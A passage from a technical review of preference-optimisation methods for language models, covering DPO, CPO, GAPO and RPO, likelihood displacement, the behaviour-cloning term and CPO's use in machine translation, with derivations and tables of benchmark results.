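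This result is derived from the loss, not from experiments, and it describes only the start of training. The effect also depends on beta. At beta = 0.01, the two weights in the first table would be 0.57 and 0.43, and mislabelled pairs would matter only slightly more than under DPO. A large negative margin may also occur only because the chosen response is long. Methods that average log-probabilities over tokens mostly avoid this problem.

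Giving more weight to pairs where the reference model disagrees with the label can also help. DOTA, the prompt-selection system in the previous section, beat random selection by favouring the same cases that a reference-free loss weights most. HyPO's clipping restores the full reference-free weight on these pairs, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may amplify the error when the label is wrong and the reference model is right.

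A developer can check for this before training by running the SFT model once over the dataset to compute the policy margin of every pair. They can then adjust the margins for length and relabel a sample of the pairs with the most negative ones. The new labels show whether training would mostly correct the model or teach it errors.

### GAPO and the tests with flipped labels

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, address the same ambiguity. They point out that a low margin may belong to a useful hard example or to a noisy label, and that ordinary losses treat the two alike. Their method, GAPO, has no fixed reference model. Instead, it measures how easily each pair's margin collapses:

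1. For a batch of pairs, compute the average margin, using log-probabilities per token.
2. Move the policy's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers this average fastest. The result is a temporary "anchor" model.
3. Measure how far each pair's margin falls between the policy and the anchor. This fall is the anchor gap, $\Gamma$.
4. Restore the policy and train it with pair weights of $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant.

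With $\beta$ = 2.5 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, a pair with a gap of 0.1 has a weight of 0.56, and one with a gap of 0.5 has a weight of 0.32. The weight now depends only on how much a small change in the parameters changes the margin, not on whether the policy agrees with the label.

In one run, Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and tracked 2,000 pairs. After one pass over the data, the average weight of flipped pairs was 16.9% lower than that of correct ones. Of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% were flipped, compared with 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. GAPO therefore tends to give mislabelled pairs less weight, but about 70% of the pairs it suppresses most are correct. This correction is also small compared with the twentyfold difference in the worked example.

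The table compares GAPO and HyPO with other methods on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The GAPO and HyPO experiments both used UltraFeedback prompts for training and largely followed the set-up of the SimPO paper.

| Starting model | Tested by | DPO | CPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | Yuan and colleagues | 24.3 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 (HyPO) |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | Cho and colleagues | 18.2 | 10.8 | 22.0 | 25.0 (GAPO) |
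| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yuan and colleagues | 40.9 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 49.5 (HyPO) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Cho and colleagues | 40.3 | 28.9 | 44.7 | 47.4 (GAPO) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yuan and colleagues | 35.1 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 (HyPO) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Cho and colleagues | 26.8 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 35.7 (GAPO) |

Scores for the same method differ by up to 11.5 points between the two papers, so these results do not show whether HyPO or GAPO is better. Within each row, CPO scores below DPO, and SimPO scores above it. Neither CPO nor SimPO uses a reference model, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain either result.

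GAPO takes about twice as long per step as SimPO. With Mistral, SimPO scored 33.0 after two passes, still lower than GAPO after one. Over three more random seeds, GAPO averaged 34.5 and SimPO 31.4.

The tests with flipped labels are less conclusive. With 20% of labels flipped, SimPO's score with Mistral fell from 32.1 to 25.1 and GAPO's from 35.7 to 27.8. Both methods lost about 22% of their score, so GAPO's lead with noisy labels came mainly from the lead it already had with clean ones. Dr.DPO, which keeps the reference model, scored 27.4 with the flipped labels, 2.3 points more than SimPO. The derivation would suggest this result, but Dr.DPO also has its own protection against noise. The comparison does not include ordinary DPO.

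A second experiment does include DPO. It uses a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and measures the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 20%, depending on length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
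| 40%, depending on length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

In the last two rows, the flips made shorter answers look better. Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO there, and GAPO had no advantage over DPO at 40%. This experiment does not include SimPO or CPO. A direct test of the derivation would train DPO and the contrast term on the same flipped labels, tune beta for each, and record how much weight the flipped pairs receive.

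### Several reference models

If a reference model provides useful guidance, several good ones might provide more. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested this in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, using a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the policy on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF and measured how many test pairs it ranked correctly, after correcting for length.

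They compared several ways of combining the reference models, including four of their own. On SafeRLHF, DPO with a single reference model beat every combination for six of the seven choices. The pattern was the same on UltraFeedback, except that one combination, which weighted each model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, scored higher than the single models, by a margin that was small compared with the variation between runs.

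One existing method, MRPO, combines the reference models into a single probability,

$$\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\left(\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one. This is a harmonic mean, so the lowest probability dominates. If two equally weighted models give a response log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the combined value is −59.3. The chosen response may then get its reference probability from one model and the rejected response from another, which makes the reference margin erratic. On UltraFeedback, whose responses are long, training with MRPO's original weights broke down within five batches. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that conflicting KL terms may also blur the training signal.

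They conclude that the choice of reference model matters little, that the reference model serves mainly as a check on coherence, and that most of the signal comes from the preference pairs. The small differences between single reference models support the first conclusion. The evidence for the second is weaker, because ranking existing pairs does not show whether a model's own text is coherent, and the main comparison has no run without a reference model.

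Pre-DPO raised its scores by changing the reference model, which only seems to contradict the first point. Its guiding reference model started from the same SFT model as the policy and had already been trained on the same pairs, so its margins reflected what that policy could learn from that dataset. A larger model from another family doesn't provide this information, however good it is.

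## Adding a behaviour-cloning term

The DPO loss, which uses a reference model, and CPO's contrast term, which does not, both depend on the policy only through the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Both can therefore fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops by more. CPO's behaviour-cloning term counters this by directly rewarding a high probability of the chosen response.

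Suppose the policy, which is also the reference model, gives the chosen response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10. Training at beta = 0.1 could lead to either of these outcomes:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss | NLL of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Outcome A | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
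| Outcome B | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 3.91 |

DPO gives both outcomes the same loss because the chosen response is 200 times as probable as the rejected one in each. This failure to distinguish the outcomes is sometimes called "likelihood underdetermination". In outcome B, nearly all the probability has gone to responses that appear in no pair.

An NLL term separates the two outcomes. From the start to outcome B, the DPO loss falls by 0.20 and the NLL rises by 2.30. If the NLL is added to the loss with a coefficient $\lambda$ above 0.20/2.30, or about 0.09, the total loss rises. CPO's contrast term gives almost the same threshold, and CPO sets $\lambda$ to 1.

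### Why the chosen response loses probability

Underdetermination explains how the chosen response can lose probability, but not why it so often does in practice. Several explanations each account for part of why it is so common.

*3D-Properties* (2024) looks at the gradient of the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\beta\omega}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\beta\omega}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

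The loss gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is larger than that for the chosen response by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which is 2 at the start of the example and 200 in outcome B. In outcome B, halving the rejected response's probability would widen the margin as much as doubling the chosen one's, but the first changes the probability by 0.00005 and the second by 0.02. This helps to explain why the probabilities of rejected responses collapse. It doesn't explain why those of chosen responses fall too, because training adjusts shared parameters, and the loss gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size.

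*From r to Q\** (2024) argues that a fall is to be expected after SFT. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

If SFT used the chosen responses, they resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability has to fall as the policy moves away from that model. If the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, the average log-probability over all responses must fall, but the average for the chosen ones can still rise if the average for the rejected ones falls by more. Some decline therefore indicates only that the policy has changed.

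However, SFT cannot be the whole cause. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) saw chosen responses lose probability in models that had not been through SFT, and even when they trained on a single pair. They call this "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

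### Likelihood displacement with one-token answers

In Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment, each prompt contains a statement, and the model outputs one token to indicate agreement or disagreement. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over the prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
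|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

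The worst results came from preference pairs whose two responses had similar meanings. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A training step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's, which raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction.

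An invented example with two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, shows how the wrong token can become more likely. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden vector changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end with 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, as the loss requires, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled.

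The example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which favour the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the chosen token never loses probability if the token vectors change while the hidden vector stays fixed. Displacement here therefore depends on changes to the hidden vector, which all tokens share.

### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden vectors at every position. If $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

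$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback by this score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. The chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring group.

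Edit distance did not predict the effect. This matters for anyone who selects pairs by DCRM, which favours a small edit distance, because two responses can share most of their words and still have a low CHES score, or the reverse. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer. Hidden vectors from different responses usually have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response makes the first term of the formula larger. A length-normalised version of the score reduces this bias.

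Displacement can make a model less safe, as an experiment by Razin and colleagues shows. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already tuned to follow instructions, write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over other answers and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the training's only aim was to make the models refuse.

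They compared this with three alternatives: adding an SFT term, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
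| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on the human-labelled set | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still became far less probable. A fall in chosen log-probability therefore does not by itself show that training has failed. The pairs left after filtering mostly contrasted a refusal with an answer that complied, which was the difference the developers wanted the model to learn. Adding the SFT term instead left the uninformative pairs in the dataset. When both answers complied with an unsafe request, the term also trained the model to copy one of them, which may partly explain why it did less well.

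Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably often benign in that setting. It is most dangerous when both responses show the same relevant behaviour and the model could easily shift to the opposite one.

### From a constraint to the full CPO loss

In the CPO paper, Xu and colleagues introduce the behaviour-cloning term as a constraint. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from. The policy should minimise the contrast term while staying close to $\pi_w$:

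$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]<\epsilon$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty, $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. For one prompt, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_y\pi_w(y\mid x)\log\pi_w(y\mid x)-\sum_y\pi_w(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

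The first sum doesn't depend on the policy, so training can ignore it. The second is the expected log-probability of a chosen response, and the chosen responses in the dataset provide an estimate of it. With $\lambda=1$, the full loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Xu and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that $\pi_w$ gives each chosen response a probability of 1. The derivation here does not need that assumption, which undermined their upper-bound theorem. Its weak point is that setting the multiplier $\lambda$ to 1 fixes a tolerance $\epsilon$ that nobody has chosen or measured, since each tolerance has its own value of $\lambda$.

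*Contrastive Preference Optimization* credits the regulariser to *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). That paper trained policies without a reward model for sequential tasks such as simulated robot control, by contrasting the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected behaviour. "Behaviour cloning" is the usual term in robot control for training a policy to copy recorded actions. For a language model, this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

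The constraint also differs from the KL penalty in RLHF, which measures divergence from the reference model, and in the opposite direction. The RLHF penalty is large if the policy often gives responses that the reference model rarely gives, whereas the behaviour-cloning penalty is large if the policy rarely gives the chosen responses. The behaviour-cloning term penalises gibberish only indirectly, because raising the probability of the chosen responses leaves less for other responses.

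The gradient shows when the term is strong enough. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small step on one pair changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

$$\beta\omega\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)+\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$$

The first part comes from the contrast term and is negative when the two gradients overlap strongly. The second part is what the SFT term adds, as Razin and colleagues prove for a single pair, and it is never negative. The chosen response therefore gains probability if

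$$\lambda>\beta\omega\left(\frac{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}-1\right)$$

Suppose beta is 0.1, the pair weight $\omega$ is 0.5, and the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's, with a cosine of 0.75 between them. The fraction is then 1.5, and any coefficient above 0.025 is enough to keep this pair from lowering the chosen response's probability. If the fraction is 3, the coefficient has to exceed 0.1. In a real batch, the other pairs move the same parameters and can still lower that probability.

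Giving the chosen log-probability more weight than the rejected one within the contrast term can have a similar effect. DPOP, a 2024 variant of DPO, does this only when the chosen response's log-probability has fallen below its initial value. It doesn't change the loss for other pairs, but unlike CPO, it needs the initial log-probabilities.

### The SFT term as a guard against over-optimisation

There is a deeper argument for the term than keeping the chosen response probable. It can limit over-optimisation, in which a policy moves towards responses that a reward model, or DPO's implicit reward, overrates. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, guard against it by looking for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward model:

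$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y$ is a response from the policy, $y'$ comes from a baseline such as the chosen responses, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs. The inner minimisation finds a reward model that fits the labels but scores the policy's responses low compared with the baseline's. A larger $\eta$ means more pessimism. If the pairs contain no information about a response, the reward model can give it a very low score without fitting the labels any worse, so training does not push the policy towards it.

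This looks much harder to train than DPO, but it reduces to a simple loss:

1. Under certain conditions on the set of possible reward models, swapping the maximum and the minimum leads to the same policy.
2. For a fixed reward model, the best policy is the $\pi^*$ from the derivation of DPO, and its reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$.
3. This leaves $\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y')$, which equals $-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$.
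4. Writing the reward in terms of the policy in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ as well turns it into the DPO loss.

With the chosen responses as the baseline, and without the constant that involves only the reference model, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

which is DPO with an SFT term. Liu and colleagues call it regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

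Training with the added behaviour-cloning term provably produces a policy that comes close to any policy whose responses the dataset covers well. The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of pairs $N$. This requires less of the data than the global coverage that Song and colleagues showed DPO to need, since the dataset no longer has to cover bad responses. But the bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. For $R = 5$ this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size. The proof also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out consistently biased labellers.

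The benefit is clearest when there are very few possible responses. In the earlier example with three responses and a single pair, adding the SFT term leaves one solution, which puts all the probability on the chosen response. The effect is much weaker in ordinary text. Raising the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response from −40 to −30 still leaves practically all the probability on other responses. The probability of its average token rises from about 0.82 to 0.86, which leaves less for other tokens at each position. Once the policy samples a token that departs from the chosen response, the term has no direct influence on what follows.

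Liu and colleagues tested RPO with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. The SFT term kept the chosen responses' log-probability well above its level under DPO. The gains in quality were smaller:

| Measure | Mistral-based, DPO | Mistral-based, RPO | Gemma-based, DPO | Gemma-based, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
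| MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chats scored out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Direct comparisons won, judged by GPT-4 | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |

The direct comparisons used only 150 prompts per model, so chance alone could produce a result of 56%. In a test with the Gemma-based model, RPO scored 49.9 on GSM8K, compared with 45.3 for DPO and 45.4 for the starting model. On science questions and programming, RPO did about as well as DPO or somewhat better. The term seems likely to help with mathematics, because a correct solution allows few alternatives at each step, but these results come from one run of one model.

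### Summed or averaged over tokens

The NLL coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing how the code computes the NLL. The CPO formula sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens in both terms, but standard cross-entropy functions average over tokens by default. An implementation can therefore easily end up with a summed contrast term and an averaged NLL.

Suppose the chosen response has 50 tokens, beta is 0.1, the pair weight is 0.5 and the NLL coefficient is 1. The contrast term multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. A summed NLL adds 1 to the chosen response's multiplier, while an NLL averaged over tokens adds 1/50 = 0.02.

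| Length of the chosen response | NLL | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | Summed | 1.05 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 50 tokens | Averaged | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 300 tokens | Summed | 1.05 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 300 tokens | Averaged | 0.053 | 0.05 | 1.07 |

CPO is close to plain SFT when the NLL is summed, but averaging the NLL makes it a contrast method with a mild correction that weakens as responses get longer. In the translation experiments, CPO did much better than SFT on the same chosen responses. That would be surprising with a summed NLL, where the ratio is 21, so those runs probably used an averaged one.

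A run's logs show whether the code sums or averages the NLL over tokens. If the tokens of a 50-token response have an average log-probability of −0.5, the summed NLL is 25 and the averaged NLL is 0.5.

The balance also shifts towards SFT over long runs, because the pair weight $\omega$ falls as the margin grows while the weight of the NLL stays constant. When $\omega$ has fallen to 0.05, the contrast term's weight on each token's gradient is only 0.005, a quarter of the 0.02 from an NLL averaged over a 50-token response.

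### Setting the coefficient

Yuan and colleagues provide the most useful sweep of SFT coefficients for DPO on chat data. They trained a Llama 3 8B SFT model on UltraFeedback using DPO with an added SFT term, and tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. That loss is 0.69, so the unweighted NLL must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too small for a sum over a whole answer.

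The best coefficient, 0.03, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 26.1 but left the raw win rate at 21.9. The share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose from 55.9% to 56.3%. Since Yuan and colleagues picked the coefficient by its AlpacaEval score, the 1.8-point gain is probably slightly inflated. Clipping the reference margin, which changes only the pair weights, helped more in the same set-up.

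Other papers report very different coefficients, partly because they are on different scales. In RPO the coefficient is $\eta\beta$, with $\eta$ = 0.005. Its training details also list values of 0.01 and 0.05 as "eta", but these are probably values of $\beta$. The table converts each coefficient to its equivalent for a token-averaged NLL, assuming a 300-token response.

| Experiment | Coefficient | Equivalent for an averaged NLL |
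|---|---|---|
| RPO on chat data | 0.00005 and 0.00025, summed | 0.015 and 0.075 |
| RPO on mathematics, science and code | 0.2, averaged | 0.2 |
| DPO with SFT term, Yuan and colleagues | 0.03, probably averaged | 0.03 |
| CPO | 1 | 1 if averaged, 300 if summed |

If these readings are right, the chat experiments point to a weak term, with a coefficient of a few hundredths. CPO's coefficient is at least ten times as large. One reason may be that CPO's translation data has short outputs and few acceptable answers, and copying a good translation is nearly always useful. CPO also has no reference model, so it needs something else to keep the text fluent.

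The theory behind RPO doesn't give a value for the coefficient on the behaviour-cloning term. Its proof sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset, so the coefficient, which is their product, shrinks as $1/N$. In practice, people keep $\beta$ fixed whatever the value of $N$.

For a new dataset, a reasonable sweep of the coefficient on an averaged NLL term is 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The run at zero shows whether the term helps at all. The runs should share the same beta at first, because changing beta also alters the balance between the preference loss and the NLL term. The best basis for choosing between the runs is the quality of their generated answers to held-out prompts. The total loss is not comparable across runs because its scale changes with the coefficient, and the log-probability of the chosen responses will nearly always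 be highest with the largest coefficient.

### What the term copies

The contrast term uses only the difference between the two responses, while the behaviour-cloning (NLL) term uses everything in the chosen one. If both responses contain the same factual error, its effect on the contrast term largely cancels, but the behaviour-cloning term still trains the model to repeat it.

For the same reason, the term makes the absolute quality of the chosen responses more important than the correctness of the labels. Copying the slightly worse of two excellent answers does little harm, but the better of two poor answers isn't worth copying even if it is labelled correctly. Mislabelled pairs have less relative influence than under the contrast term alone, where a reference-free loss can give them more than half of the initial weight. The NLL term weights all chosen responses equally, so if 20% of pairs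 are mislabelled, they make up about 20% of what the model copies. However, the model keeps copying them with the same weight throughout training.

The preference and behaviour-cloning terms conflict when the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones but no better than the model's own. Delta learning deliberately uses such pairs. In the section-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, SFT on the chosen kind of answer reduced the number of headings, while DPO greatly increased it. A loss with both terms would push the number in both directions, and the coefficient on the behaviour-cloning term would determine the net effect. The same conflict could arise with the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs, since SFT on their chosen responses made the model worse. For such data, the coefficient should be very small or zero.

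A quick check is to run SFT alone on the chosen responses before any preference training. If the model gets worse, a strong behaviour-cloning term will tend to make it worse too.

### What to log during training

The total loss hides most of what can go wrong, because either term can fall while the other rises. These measurements separate the cases:

- **The contrast loss and the NLL, separately.** If the NLL falls and the contrast loss stays near its starting value, the run is mostly SFT and the coefficient is too large.
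- **The chosen and rejected log-probabilities, per token, on training and held-out pairs.** A slow fall in the chosen value with a faster one in the rejected value is common and often harmless. A steep fall in both is a reason to read samples at once. If the chosen value rises on training pairs but falls on held-out ones, the model is memorising.
- **Answers to a fixed set of prompts, sampled every few hundred steps.** Catastrophic displacement shows up here as answers with the opposite meaning, such as compliance where the model used to refuse. Drift towards uncovered responses can show up as repetition, gibberish or a sudden change in length.
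- **The log-probability that the starting model gives to those answers.** If it drops steeply while the preference loss keeps improving, the policy is moving into territory that the pairs don't cover. A reference-free run needs the starting model only for this occasional check.
- **The same curves for the pairs with the highest CHES scores.** If the chosen log-probability collapses mainly there, removing those pairs is likely to work better than raising the coefficient.

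## CPO in machine translation: a worked case

Xu and colleagues developed CPO to improve the translation model ALMA-13B-LoRA. The model is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with further training on non-English text, followed by SFT on a small set of human translations. It was one of the best translation models of its size but was behind GPT-4 and the winners of WMT, an annual translation competition.

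### Model translations against human ones

SFT on human translations makes sense only if they are better than the model's own. To check this, Xu and colleagues compared the human translations in FLORES-200, which has 2,009 sentences per language pair, with translations by ALMA and GPT-4. They covered German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, each to and from English. They scored the translations with two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which are models of about 10 billion parameters each, trained on human quality ratings to score a translation from the source text alone.

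| Translation | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.31 | 88.82 | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 88.33 | 92.68 | 85.62 | 93.07 |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 94.66 | 87.30 | 94.21 |

ALMA's translations into English scored above the human ones for 73% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 60% on XCOMET. For translation out of English, the human translations had the best average scores, but ALMA's scored higher for 42% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 35% on XCOMET.

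The origin of the sentences probably explains much of the difference between the two directions. Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) note in *X-ALMA* that all languages in FLORES-200 share the same English source sentences. For translation into English, the "human translation" is therefore the original sentence, and the model's source text is itself a translation. The CPO paper's example of a flawed human translation is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." Michel Martelly was president of Haiti, and the sentence apparently means that he was on his fifth electoral council. The Chinese version says that he was selected for the council for the fifth time, and both ALMA and GPT-4 followed it. Their translations match the Chinese better and deserve their higher metric scores, but this is poor evidence that human translators do worse than models.

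### The preference data and the training run

To build a preference pair for each sentence, Xu and colleagues scored the same three translations by the average of the two metrics. They took the highest-scoring translation as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and dropped the third. This gave about 20,000 pairs. All three translations come from strong sources, so the rejected one is often good, with a small fault such as an omitted detail.

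Human raters supplied up to 2,000 more preference pairs by comparing Google Translate's and GPT-4's German and Chinese translations of Wikipedia sentences. They rated 23% of the comparisons as ties. Adding the human labels changed the average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English from 85.75 to 85.74, so the metric-labelled pairs account for almost all of the result.

The training run was small, with one pass over the roughly 22,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 170 steps. It used a beta of 0.1 and produced the model ALMA-13B-R. The table gives averages over the five languages on WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022.

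| Model | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | BLEU, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA (start) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 31.87 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 30.90 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 30.87 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with an NLL term | 84.74 | 93.53 | – | 82.42 | 89.05 |
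| CPO (ALMA-13B-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 27.03 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 33.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 38.98 | 81.19 | 87.13 |

CPO gained 3.1 points on KIWI-XXL when translating out of English, while SFT and DPO both fell slightly below the starting model. CPO gained 0.9 points when translating into English, and SFT alone gained about half that.

BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one, fell by 4.8 points for translation out of English. Xu and colleagues use a published scale that converts a difference in a metric into the chance that people would agree with it. On that scale, people should agree with the KIWI-XXL gain over 90% of the time and with the BLEU loss at least 85% of the time, so the two predictions conflict. They argue that BLEU is out of date because strong models can express the same meaning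 in many different words. COMET-22, a trained metric that also uses the human translation, rose from 87.00 to 87.74, which supports their argument to some extent.

### What the ablations isolate

Adding CPO's behaviour-cloning term, an NLL loss, to DPO closes most of the gap between the two methods. In translation out of English, CPO scores 3.67 points higher than DPO on KIWI-XXL, and adding the NLL term to DPO recovers 2.67 of those points. In translation into English, DPO with the NLL term and CPO differ by only 0.01 points. Most of CPO's advantage over DPO therefore comes from behaviour cloning rather than from dropping the reference model.

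Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) reported similar results in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, using a different translation model, TowerInstruct-7B, and different preference data. For translation out of English, CPO scored 85.05 on COMET, DPO with an NLL term scored 84.99, and plain DPO scored 84.64. Plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected translations.

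The contrast term is necessary too, since SFT on the chosen translations did much worse than CPO at translating out of English. CPO also needs realistic rejected translations. In one run, Xu and colleagues replaced each rejected translation with a copy of the chosen one in which they had randomly deleted words and swapped neighbouring ones. The KIWI-XXL score out of English fell from 85.74 to 83.13, a loss of 85% of CPO's gain. A good translation model rarely makes such errors, so it learns little from being trained to avoid them.

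The best source of candidate translations depended on the language direction. Leaving out ALMA's translations hurt performance most when translating from English, while leaving out GPT-4's hurt most when translating into English.

### The same metrics chose the data and graded the result

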